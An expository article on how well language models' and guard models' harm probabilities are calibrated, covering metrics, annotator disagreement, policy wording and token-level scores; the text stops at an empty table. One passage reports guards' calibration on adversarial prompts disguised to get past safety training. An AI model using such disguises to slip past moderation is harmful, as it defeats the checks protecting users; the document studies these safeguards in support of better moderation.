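# Calibration of Stated and Token-Level Probabilities in Language Models' Harm Judgements

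## Harm judgements, probabilities and how calibration is measured

Online platforms and operators of chat assistants use language models to judge whether posts, users' questions and assistants' answers are harmful. The model often gives a probability with its verdict, which can determine what happens to the text. For example, a platform might immediately remove everything above 0.9 and send anything between 0.4 and 0.9 to a human moderator. These thresholds only work as intended if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the items to which a calibrated model gives 0.8, 80% turn out as predicted.

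The sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools" is labelled toxic in ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, although it contains no slur. When Hu (2026) gave the sentence to several small open-weight models in *Safety-Flag*, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not.

Suppose someone asks such a model for a verdict and for the probability that the sentence is harmful, and the model writes "unsafe, 0.9". The 0.9 is a verbalised probability, a term that *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced for uncertainty that a model expresses in language. Before the model writes a word, it also assigns a weight to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. "Unsafe" might have 97% of the combined weight of "safe" and "unsafe", which gives it a token-level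 probability of 0.97. Both figures are invented, and the two kinds of probability need not agree. Hu recorded both for each item: a written score from 1 to 10, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weight on the letter of the chosen option.

The models in that comparison were mostly chat models, which are general-purpose language models trained to follow instructions. Hu also ran four guard models, which developers have fine-tuned only to label text as safe or unsafe; Meta's Llama Guard is the best known. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish two tasks for a guard. In prompt classification, it judges the user's message. In response classification, it reads the user's message and the assistant's answer, and judges the answer. The two verdicts can differ. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions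 is harmful, but the assistant's refusal is not. Most guards first label the text safe or unsafe, then name a category of harm if it is unsafe. Liu and colleagues measured only the first step, because the categories vary too much between guards.

### Harm probability and confidence

The harm probability, p, is the probability a model gives to "this text is harmful". The verdict is "unsafe" if p is above one half and "safe" otherwise. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its own verdict, so for a yes/no question it is the larger of p and 1 − p. A model with a harm probability of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.9 in "safe". Someone who takes an unlabelled 0.9 in a log file for a harm probability may therefore mistake a "safe" verdict for an "unsafe" one.

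Most studies measure the calibration of confidence, the probability a model gives to its top-ranked class. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 measures and describes this form of calibration as the most common. Liu and colleagues use it for guard models, and so does Hu, whose plots start at 0.5 because confidence in a two-way verdict cannot be lower. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) instead defines calibration error on the probability that the true label is 1, which is the harm probability when 1 stands for "harmful".

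A model's calibration can look very different depending on whether it is measured on confidence in the verdict or on the probability of harm. For example, a model might give 100 verdicts, each with confidence 0.8. It labels 50 texts "unsafe" and is right about 30 of them, and it labels the other 50 "safe" and is right about all of them. Since 80 of the 100 verdicts are correct, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the "unsafe" texts have a harm probability of 0.8 and only 60% are harmful, while the "safe" texts have a harm probability of 0.2 and none are harmful. A moderator who relies on the harm probability would therefore overestimate the risk by 0.2 in both groups.

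### Calibration and the expected calibration error

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition that most later work adopts. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1, its verdicts with confidence c are correct with probability c. Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts. As Lane points out, a single verdict is either right (1) or wrong (0), so any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 differs from the outcome. Because calibration depends on the set, a model may be calibrated on one collection of texts and badly miscalibrated on another.

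Few verdicts share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The plain diagram does not show how many verdicts each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a point far below the diagonal may reflect only a few verdicts.

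The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For N verdicts in total, with n_b of them in bin b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Here is a small case. A model gives 100 verdicts. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 48 of those are correct, which is 80%. Forty have confidence 0.65, and 26 of those are correct, which is 65%. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none:

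ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

The model is overconfident when its confidence is highest but well calibrated elsewhere, which we cannot tell from the 0.09 alone. Some authors also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

### Why a low ECE is not enough

On a test set where half the texts are harmful, a model that gives every text a harm probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0, but it is useless because it scores a death threat the same as a cake recipe. A constant answer can be perfectly calibrated at any base rate (the share of harmful items in the stream). If one text in ten is harmful, a model that always answers 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but never singles out a harmful text.

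These models lack discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to one group than to another. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn member of the first group scores higher than a randomly drawn member of the second, with ties counting one half. Perfect separation gives 1 and a constant score gives 0.5. Work on harm judgements uses two AUROCs, one comparing the harm probabilities of harmful and harmless texts and the other comparing the confidence of correct and wrong verdicts. Only the second can be computed for the 100 verdicts above. It is 0.59, so the model's confidence only weakly distinguishes wrong verdicts from correct ones.

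A proper score takes in calibration and discrimination together. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* states the condition that makes *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) useful here: a score is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p can expect no better result from reporting any other number, and strictly proper if every other number does worse. Plain accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because it only registers which side of one half a forecast falls on. The two standard strictly proper scores are these, with y equal to 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

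- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)².
- Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the true label.

Lower is better for both scores. They are the same whether computed from the harm probability or from the confidence, because a harm probability of 0.1 on a harmless text incurs the same penalty as a confidence of 0.9 in a correct "safe" judgement.

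The Brier score splits into two parts, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the average squared gap between the score and the observed frequency. Refinement loss is the error that would remain if every score were replaced with that frequency, because items with the same score still differ in outcome. For the 100 verdicts, the calibration loss is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135 and the refinement loss is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.187. They sum to a Brier score of 0.2005, so nearly all of this model's error comes from poor discrimination. The model that always answers 0.5 has no calibration loss and a refinement loss of 0.25.

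Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The 12 wrong verdicts at 0.95 account for more than half of the total log loss in the example, and one wrong verdict at a confidence of exactly 1 would make it infinite. Both scores depend on how difficult the dataset is, so they should be compared only on the same items. The useless model that always answers 0.1 on a stream with 10% harmful texts has a Brier score of 0.09, which is far better than 0.2005 only because the stream is easier.

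Many platforms want to know how many errors would remain among the other verdicts if people checked the least confident ones. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) defines the terms for measuring this. Coverage is the share of items that the model still decides alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over evenly spaced coverages, so lower is better. In the example, the risk is 0.26 at full coverage and falls to 0.20 if people take over the forty verdicts with confidence 0.65. The AURC is about 0.21, and it would be about 0.04 if every wrong verdict ranked below every correct one.

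AURC depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve throughout if and only if it has the better ROC curve throughout. This equivalence does not hold when their accuracies differ, and a model can then have a better AURC simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

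Suppose now that someone notices the overconfidence in the example and replaces every 0.95 with 0.80.

| Measure | Original scores | After 0.95 becomes 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2005 | 0.187 |
| Log loss | 0.643 | 0.559 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AURC | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The order of the verdicts has not changed, so AUROC and AURC do not change either. Among real moderators, too, a model with a lower ECE can make more errors on its most confident verdicts. Among Hu's chat models, OLMo-2-7B had a lower token-level ECE than Gemma-2-9B, 0.127 against 0.168. Yet when Hu set aside the less confident half of the verdicts, Gemma's error rate on the remainder fell from 0.173 to 0.084, while OLMo's fell only from 0.322 to 0.247. A platform that planned to send the less confident verdicts to human reviewers would have done better with Gemma, but choosing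 by ECE would have led it to OLMo.

### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on where the bins lie. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on one large set of test prompts a confidence between 0.9 and 1. With ten bins of equal width, a single bin determines most of the result, and errors inside that bin can cancel. If half of its verdicts have confidence 0.92 and are all correct, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are correct 90% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95 and the bin adds nothing to ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation and recommends bins that hold equal numbers of items. In its experiments on image classifiers, the rankings of correction methods changed less with the number of bins when the bins held equal numbers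 of items.

Small samples bias ECE in the other direction, upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten verdicts a probability of 0.8, eight should be correct, but chance will often make it seven or nine, and the average gap is about 0.10. With a hundred verdicts it is still about 0.03. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of averaging out. Roelofs and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 items and 15 equal-width bins. ECE was systematically and substantially above zero, although the true error was zero. They found the bias worst for well-calibrated models, where small differences in ECE decide the ranking. A difference of a point or two between two moderators, each tested on 200 texts, therefore deserves little weight.

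Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting. Their method uses no bins. It learns a correction on one part of the data and measures how much that correction lowers a loss on the rest. When the loss is the Brier score, the best correction lowers it by exactly the calibration loss, which is 0.0135 in the table. A learned correction is rarely the best one, so the estimate is too low on average.

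Hu pools seven benchmarks of about 200 items each because more data reduces the small-sample bias. But pooling also brings back cancellation, this time between datasets. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a medical-imaging study, computes calibration separately for each held-out group of images and then averages the results, because overestimates in one group can offset underestimates in another when disease is more common in one of them. Similar cancellation seems to have occurred with OLMo-2-7B. Its ECE averages 0.172 over the seven benchmarks and reaches 0.446 on BeaverTails, but the pooled figure is 0.127. Small samples alone probably don't explain the gap, since Gemma's corresponding figures, from benchmarks of the same size, are almost identical at 0.171 and 0.168.

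Opposite errors on harmful and harmless texts can also cancel out when the two groups are pooled. Hu reports ECE separately for each true label. OLMo misses 54% of harmful texts, and its ECE is 0.310 on harmful texts and 0.063 on harmless ones. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so the pooled ECE would be about 0.19 if all the errors were in the same direction. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless texts, and its ECE is 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, compared with 0.368 when pooled.

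Even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly calibrated when its results are split by true label. Suppose a model gives a harm probability of 0.7 to 100 texts, 70 of which are harmful, and calls all of them unsafe with confidence 0.7. On the harmful texts every verdict is correct, so accuracy exceeds confidence by 0.3. On the harmless texts every verdict is wrong, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.7. The split by true label is good evidence of the direction in which a model errs. Splitting by verdict, which separates "unsafe" at 0.7 from "safe" at 0.7, is a fairer test of calibration because a moderator can see the verdict when the score arrives but not the true label.

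## What a probability of harm is a probability of

To check whether a model is calibrated, we need to know how each case turned out. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can look out of the window the next day. Nobody can observe in the same way whether a post was harmful, so researchers compare the model with a reference label, which may come from a few paid annotators, an expert or another language model. A harm probability of 0.7 could then mean at least three things:

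- **The label:** there is a 70% chance that the reference label says "harmful".
- **The share:** 70% of some group of people would call the text harmful.
- **The gravity:** the text would do a lot of harm, 0.7 on a scale from none to the worst imaginable.

A gravity score of 0.7 does not mean that something happens 70% of the time, so gravity is not a probability and cannot be calibrated in the sense used here. Harm probabilities may still rise with people's graded ratings of harm, and they are easy to misread as gravity scores. For example, a moderator who sorts a queue by harm probability may believe that the worst posts come first.

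### A mild insult and a coded threat

Suppose a platform that forbids insults and threats receives two posts. The first is "you absolute muppet", which every reader calls rude but which does very little damage. The second is "nice evening for a barbecue on Elm Street", and a local gang uses "barbecue" to mean arson. Two readers in ten know this, and the rest take it as a remark about the weather. Three randomly chosen annotators vote on each post, and the majority sets the reference label. The figures are invented.

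| | Mild insult | Coded threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority label is "harmful" | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Share of people who would call it harmful | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gravity, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The threat ranks above the insult in gravity but below it on the label and the share, so no single number can fill all three rows. Temperature scaling, like any other correction that keeps scores in the same order, therefore cannot turn a good estimate of the share into a good estimate of gravity.

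The probability that a post is labelled "harmful" can also differ from the share of people who would judge it harmful. The threat gets that label only if at least two of the three annotators know the code, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. With five annotators the probability falls to 0.06, and with one it is 0.20, the same as the share. If an expert on local gangs set the labels, the probability would be close to 1. A model that predicted the label perfectly would need a new score for the same post whenever the platform changed its labelling procedure, even if the public's opinion of the post stayed the same.

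### Google's separate ratings for probability and severity

Google's safety filters for its Gemini models distinguish the probability of harm from its severity. Developers who use Gemini through Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, receive a probability rating of negligible, low, medium or high for each category of harm, such as harassment. Google's reference page for this rating, *HarmProbability*, says the rating does not indicate severity. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines probability as the model's confidence that the content falls within the category, and severity as the degree of harm if the content is harmful. It gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence as an example of low probability with high severity.

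The distinction between probability and severity affects which content is blocked. Google's *Safety settings*, which describes an interface that blocks by probability alone, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe. On Google's cloud platform, developers can also get a severity score between 0 and 1. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows the output for a blocked response that scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity in the dangerous content category. Google rates that severity as medium, but someone who mistook the 0.95 for a severity score would think the response was close to the worst possible.

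By default, the cloud platform blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. This would help with the coded threat only if the filter detected the code. If it treated the post as a remark about the weather, both scores would presumably be low.

### Confidence in the label or variation among people

Even with severity set aside, a probability of harm could be the chance that the model's verdict matches the label or the chance that an annotator chooses a given label for the text. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that even the usual explanation of calibration is ambiguous in this way, because the "event" that should happen 70% of the time could be either one.

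The usual test of confidence pools verdicts on many texts. A test of label variation instead compares the model's probability for each text with the share of many annotators who call that text harmful. Suppose a model gives ten texts a harm probability of 0.7, and everyone calls seven of them harmful and the other three harmless. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about the share for every text. Now suppose that 70% of people call each text harmful and that a very large panel sets the label by majority vote. All ten labels will be "harmful", so a model that correctly reports the share has an accuracy of 1, a confidence of 0.7 and an ECE of 0.3.

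Confidence is useful in practice because a platform needs to know which verdicts are likely to be wrong so that it can send them to a person. But Baan and colleagues point out that most text classifiers learn from one label per text, and that their training does not reward them for representing uncertainty about whether they are correct. In 2024 they also knew of no study that had tested whether users find better-calibrated systems more trustworthy.

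On the other hand, a classifier already outputs a distribution over labels for a given text, which can naturally be read as the distribution of people's answers. Reporting a 60/40 split also preserves the minority's view, which Baan and colleagues consider a matter of fairness. But most datasets have only one annotation per text, it is unclear how many would be enough, and a careless annotator is hard to tell from one who disagrees. A single percentage can also hide differences between groups. If 90% of the people a joke targets find it harmful and 10% of everyone else do, the overall percentage depends mostly on how many people from each group were asked.

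Baan and colleagues argue in a position paper, without experiments, that the predicted distribution should represent variation among people, and that something else, such as a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes, should estimate the chance of error. I find this persuasive for moderation because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a model gives 0.5 because it cannot interpret a dialect, one reviewer who speaks the dialect can settle the matter, but if it gives 0.5 because people disagree, another reviewer only adds another opinion.

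### Where annotators of hate speech disagree

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for the source of such disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed about nearly half of the training posts and 950 of the test posts. For 405 of those 950 (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", and they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

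Those 405 posts are contested for a platform that removes only hate speech, but one that removes both kinds can treat them as unanimous. The other 545 posts are contested even under the broader policy, because at least one annotator saw nothing wrong with each post and at least one other saw something wrong.

The annotators also marked the words that led them to their label, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. In 58.2% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels for one of the 405 posts, they had both marked at least half of the words that either of them marked. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed. This suggests that they read the post alike but set different thresholds for the labels. But as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could also mean that one person misread it.

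They then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from the majority labels and another from the share of annotators who chose each label, such as 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. The third learned to imitate 106 individual annotators and averaged the results. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, and "boundary posts" are those disputed only between hate speech and offensive.

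| Trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, all disputed posts | Accuracy, boundary posts | Confidence when wrong, boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.801 | 0.579 | 0.595 | 0.710 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| Individual annotators | 0.826 | 0.545 | 0.553 | 0.495 |

Confidence on the boundary errors fell from 0.710 to 0.495, but accuracy did not improve. A classifier's verdict is the label with the highest probability, so if "offensive" falls from 0.71 to 0.50 but is still the most probable label, the wrong verdict does not change.

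The labels probably account for some of the errors. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hate speech and 40% offensive. Among panels of three that split 2–1, 60% will have a majority for "hate speech". Even a model that estimated the population's shares exactly would match these panels' majority label only 60% of the time, so its correct confidence would be 0.6. The three classifiers' accuracy on boundary posts was between 0.55 and 0.61. Nobody knows the true shares for these posts, but a better model might not have scored much higher.

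Muhumuza and colleagues describe the fall in confidence as better calibration. Confidence on errors alone is not enough to show this, because the ideal model in the example is also 0.6 confident when it is wrong. Lower confidence could still help a platform pick out contested posts for human review.

### Whether models' uncertainty follows human disagreement

The language models that now judge harm are much larger than BERT, but larger models' verdicts also differ from people's mostly where people differ from each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders in fourteen text-coding studies, holding out one of three coders at a time, and found that the models' agreement with people dropped sharply on texts that divided the coders. It attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions.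 But a model can be wrong about a divisive text and still be fully confident, so the scores have to be tested separately.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what proportion p of annotators would give a text a certain label. One of their five datasets was the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. For each post, they computed p(1 − p), which is largest when annotators are evenly split, from both the model's answer and the annotators' labels. Across 1,000 random posts, the two values had an average correlation of about 0.37, so the models could partly predict which posts annotators would disagree on. DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier the researchers trained on human labels, reached 0.55.

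The models did poorly on the most contested posts. Ni and colleagues collected 200 posts on which a third to a half of the annotators were in the minority. The average gap between the predicted and actual shares was 0.21 to 0.23, depending on how the models reasoned, and the best single result was 0.17. Always answering "50%" would give an error of at most 0.167 on each post. The models evidently underestimated how contested many of these posts were.

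Reasoning models did even worse at this. The study compared the DeepSeek-R1 family, which developers train on problems with one checkable answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Across the five datasets, the reasoning models outperformed the chat models in only 18% of comparisons on highly contested items. Ni and colleagues read 40 pairs of answers and found that in 85% of cases the reasoning models' answers treated all annotators as applying the guideline in the same way, while the chat models' answers took people's different backgrounds into account. In effect, the reasoning models answered which label was correct instead of what share of annotators would choose it.

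A model can be well calibrated against majority labels without reflecting disagreement among annotators. Ni and colleagues note that if 60% of annotators call a text harmful, a model that predicts "harmful" with 100% confidence has no calibration error against the majority label, but its prediction does not show that 40% disagreed.

Models can learn to predict the share of annotators who choose a label if they are trained on it. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, asked two chat models for a verdict and a confidence on 3,057 posts from MD-Agreement, which has five offensiveness labels per post. They converted each answer to a probability of "offensive" and compared it with the share of annotators who had chosen that label.

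| Model and training | Accuracy | Average gap from the share | Correlation with the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, untrained on the task | 0.675 | 0.269 | 0.577 |
| Qwen-3 8B, majority labels | 0.817 | 0.196 | 0.627 |
| Qwen-3 8B, labels and shares | 0.836 | 0.160 | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, untrained on the task | 0.683 | 0.316 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, majority labels | 0.818 | 0.240 | 0.617 |
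| Llama-3.1 8B, labels and shares | 0.833 | 0.169 | 0.722 |

Training on majority labels narrowed the gap but pushed many scores towards 0 or 1, even on posts that divided the annotators. Lu and colleagues' method, which also uses the shares, produced more scores in the middle. The correlations look better than those of Ni and colleagues partly because the test is easier. Scoring plainly offensive posts above plainly harmless ones raises the correlation, even if the scores don't show which posts are contested.

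In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four moderation datasets in which people had rated texts on a scale. All four models were less certain when annotators disagreed more. But on ratings that no annotator had given to the text, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. The researchers conjecture that larger models may have absorbed majority norms more strongly. Three of the datasets have only about six annotators per text, so a seventh might have given some of these ratings.

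### The label depends on the written policy

Researchers may ask annotators for their own opinion or ask them to apply a written rule whatever they think of it. Baan and colleagues note that datasets labelled under such a rule have, by definition, no variation to represent, because each text is supposed to have one correct label. Most platforms moderate under a written policy, so it seems to me natural to read their scores as the probability that a text's correct label is "harmful". Disagreement between annotators then means that someone misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear.

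In practice the label still depends on who applies it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails, a collection of safety-labelled questions and answers, and every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. If 10% of the labels in a test set change, a judge's ECE can change by up to 0.10 even if its answers don't. That is more than twice the gap of 0.04 between OLMo and Gemma in Hu's comparison.

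The wording of the policy also matters. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave chat models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by restructuring sentences or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each new version was equivalent. They also measured and subtracted the rate at which judges change their verdict when given the same prompt twice. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe".

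| Judge | Verdicts that differ on an identical rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The judges' verdicts depend on the policy's content. Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient versions, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe". The share of verdicts that changed may be higher than a platform would see, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases. But the result means that a harm probability is specific to a particular policy. A model that is well calibrated against labels from a strict policy may be badly calibrated against labels from a lenient one, even when its input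 includes the lenient policy.

Equivalent rewording had a much smaller effect, which was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Moving the exceptions alone changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. Some of the changes were on easy cases. In one, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but under the original wording the judge wrongly labelled this unsafe on every run. Moving the exceptions to the front changed the verdict to "safe".

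For the four smaller judges, between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts involved clear-cut cases and an equivalent policy. Weng and colleagues treat this range as an upper bound, because moving an exception may change which rule stands out. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge in the study, was 31%. But rewording changed its verdicts no more often than a rerun did, so these changes probably reflect its general inconsistency.

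The study recorded only verdicts, not probabilities, so it does not show whether the probabilities behind the changed verdicts had been close to one half. Stability under one policy also does not predict stability under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the main policy but the least steady under a second one, so a platform should test a judge with the policy it intends to use.

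## Probabilities read from the model's answer tokens

The weight that a language model gives to each possible next token comes from a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits of the whole vocabulary into probabilities that add up to 1. To get a token-level harm probability, researchers read the logits at the point where the verdict should come. The procedure has four steps:

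1. Fix the answer format. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tell the model to reply with "1" if a conversation meets the criteria for harm, with "0" if it does not, and with nothing else. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, write the beginning of the answer themselves, so that the label has to come next.
2. Take the logits of the two label tokens.
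3. Discard the rest of the vocabulary.
4. Renormalise, so that the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1.

If z_u is the logit of "unsafe" and z_s the logit of "safe", the harm probability is:

p = e^(z_u) / (e^(z_u) + e^(z_s)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_u − z_s))

The probability p depends only on the difference between the two logits. With logits of 12 for "unsafe" and 10 for "safe", the difference is 2 and p is 0.88. A difference of 5 gives 0.993 and a difference of −5 gives 0.007.

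### What renormalising leaves out

Suppose softmax gives "unsafe" a probability of 74%, "safe" 10% and all other tokens together 16%. Renormalising over the two labels gives 0.74 / 0.84 = 0.88. For another text, the probabilities might be 0.74%, 0.10% and 99.16%, which also give 0.88. In the second case, the model was almost certain to write something else, perhaps an apology for not discussing the text, and the score is calculated from less than 1% of the total probability. A platform should store the labels' combined probability along with the score, because the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, the labels' probabilities typically added up to nearly 1 before renormalising, but a chat model with a loosely worded prompt may put much more probability on other tokens.

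Capitalization can cause a similar problem, because "unsafe" and "Unsafe" are different tokens. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" 0.30, "Unsafe" 0.30, "safe" 0.35 and "Safe" 0.01. Someone who reads only the lower-case labels gets a harm probability of 0.46 (0.30/0.65) and a "safe" verdict. Adding the probabilities of both versions of each label first gives 0.63 (0.60/0.96) and an "unsafe" verdict.

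The choice of labels affects a model's scores more than its ranking of texts. Martin and Roger's Qwen3 models separated the two classes as well with "yes" and "no" as with "0" and "1". But the two formats' scores for individual texts agreed less closely before fine-tuning than after. Calibration depends on the exact scores, so a calibration result for one pair of labels may not hold for another.

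### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

In a study first released in October 2024, Liu and colleagues read probabilities in this way from nine open-weight guard models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Six judge both prompts and responses, and three judge only responses. Seven of the datasets contain prompts, four contain responses, and one contains adversarial prompts and the responses to them. The researchers left out commercial moderation services because their scores are not straightforward probabilities. The table gives the ECE before any correction, computed with 15 bins.

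| Guard model | Prompts: average ECE | Prompts: lowest to highest | Responses: average ECE | Responses: lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.090–0.681 | 0.227 | 0.142–0.291 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 | 0.122–0.347 | 0.232 | 0.128–0.299 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.076–0.334 | 0.240 | 0.111–0.323 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.080–0.505 | 0.261 | 0.181–0.309 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.082–0.594 | 0.194 | 0.152–0.256 |
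| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044–0.338 | 0.188 | 0.128–0.233 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 | 0.151–0.525 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 | 0.131–0.256 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 | 0.077–0.177 |

WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Results often differ more between datasets than between guards, so a guard's average is weak evidence of how it will do on a new platform.

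WildGuard's lead on prompts also depends on which datasets are included in the average. Two of the seven, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that confidently flags everything gets a very low ECE on them. WildGuard's ECE on these two was 0.044 and 0.063. Without them, its average rises to 0.181, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest average, at 0.155.

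Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident. Part of their evidence is that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard were over 90% confident in most of their verdicts on the WildGuardMix test prompts. The two Aegis models and MD-Judge were less extreme. Many of the errors were harmful prompts judged safe. On the same test prompts, Llama-Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, so about a third of its "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts.

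But overconfidence cannot explain all of the miscalibration. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong verdicts in that bin, so overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the guard's overall error rate. On SimpleSafetyTests, Llama-Guard missed 13% of the prompts and had an ECE of 0.326. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for ECE, at least 0.196 of this must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Llama-Guard2 missed 8% and had an ECE of 0.265, so at least 0.185 must come from underconfidence. Lowering every confidence score would make this underconfidence worse.

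Calibration on prompts was even worse when attackers disguised their requests to get past safety training. The guards were generally better calibrated on the responses to these adversarial prompts, but their ECE depended heavily on which model wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar, another open chat model. WildGuard's ranged from 0.092 on Qwen's responses to 0.373 on Koala's. Each of the ten groups of responses had only 33 to 69 items, so chance probably explains part of the spread. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0 on GPT-4's responses, because these were plain refusals and easy to judge.

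Liu and colleagues suspect that guards generalise poorly when they are trained on responses from a single model, as the Llama and Aegis guards were. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of models. Their average ECE across the ten groups was 0.186 to 0.201, lower than the 0.248 to 0.317 of the Llama and Aegis guards, but their ECE varied between groups at least as much as the Aegis guards' did. HarmBench's developers had also used the same test responses to validate their classifiers, which may have improved the HarmBench results.

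### Empty messages

To measure a guard's bias when there is nothing to judge, Liu and colleagues gave the six prompt guards a message containing only a space. They then replaced the space with the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability of "safe".

| Guard model | A single space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
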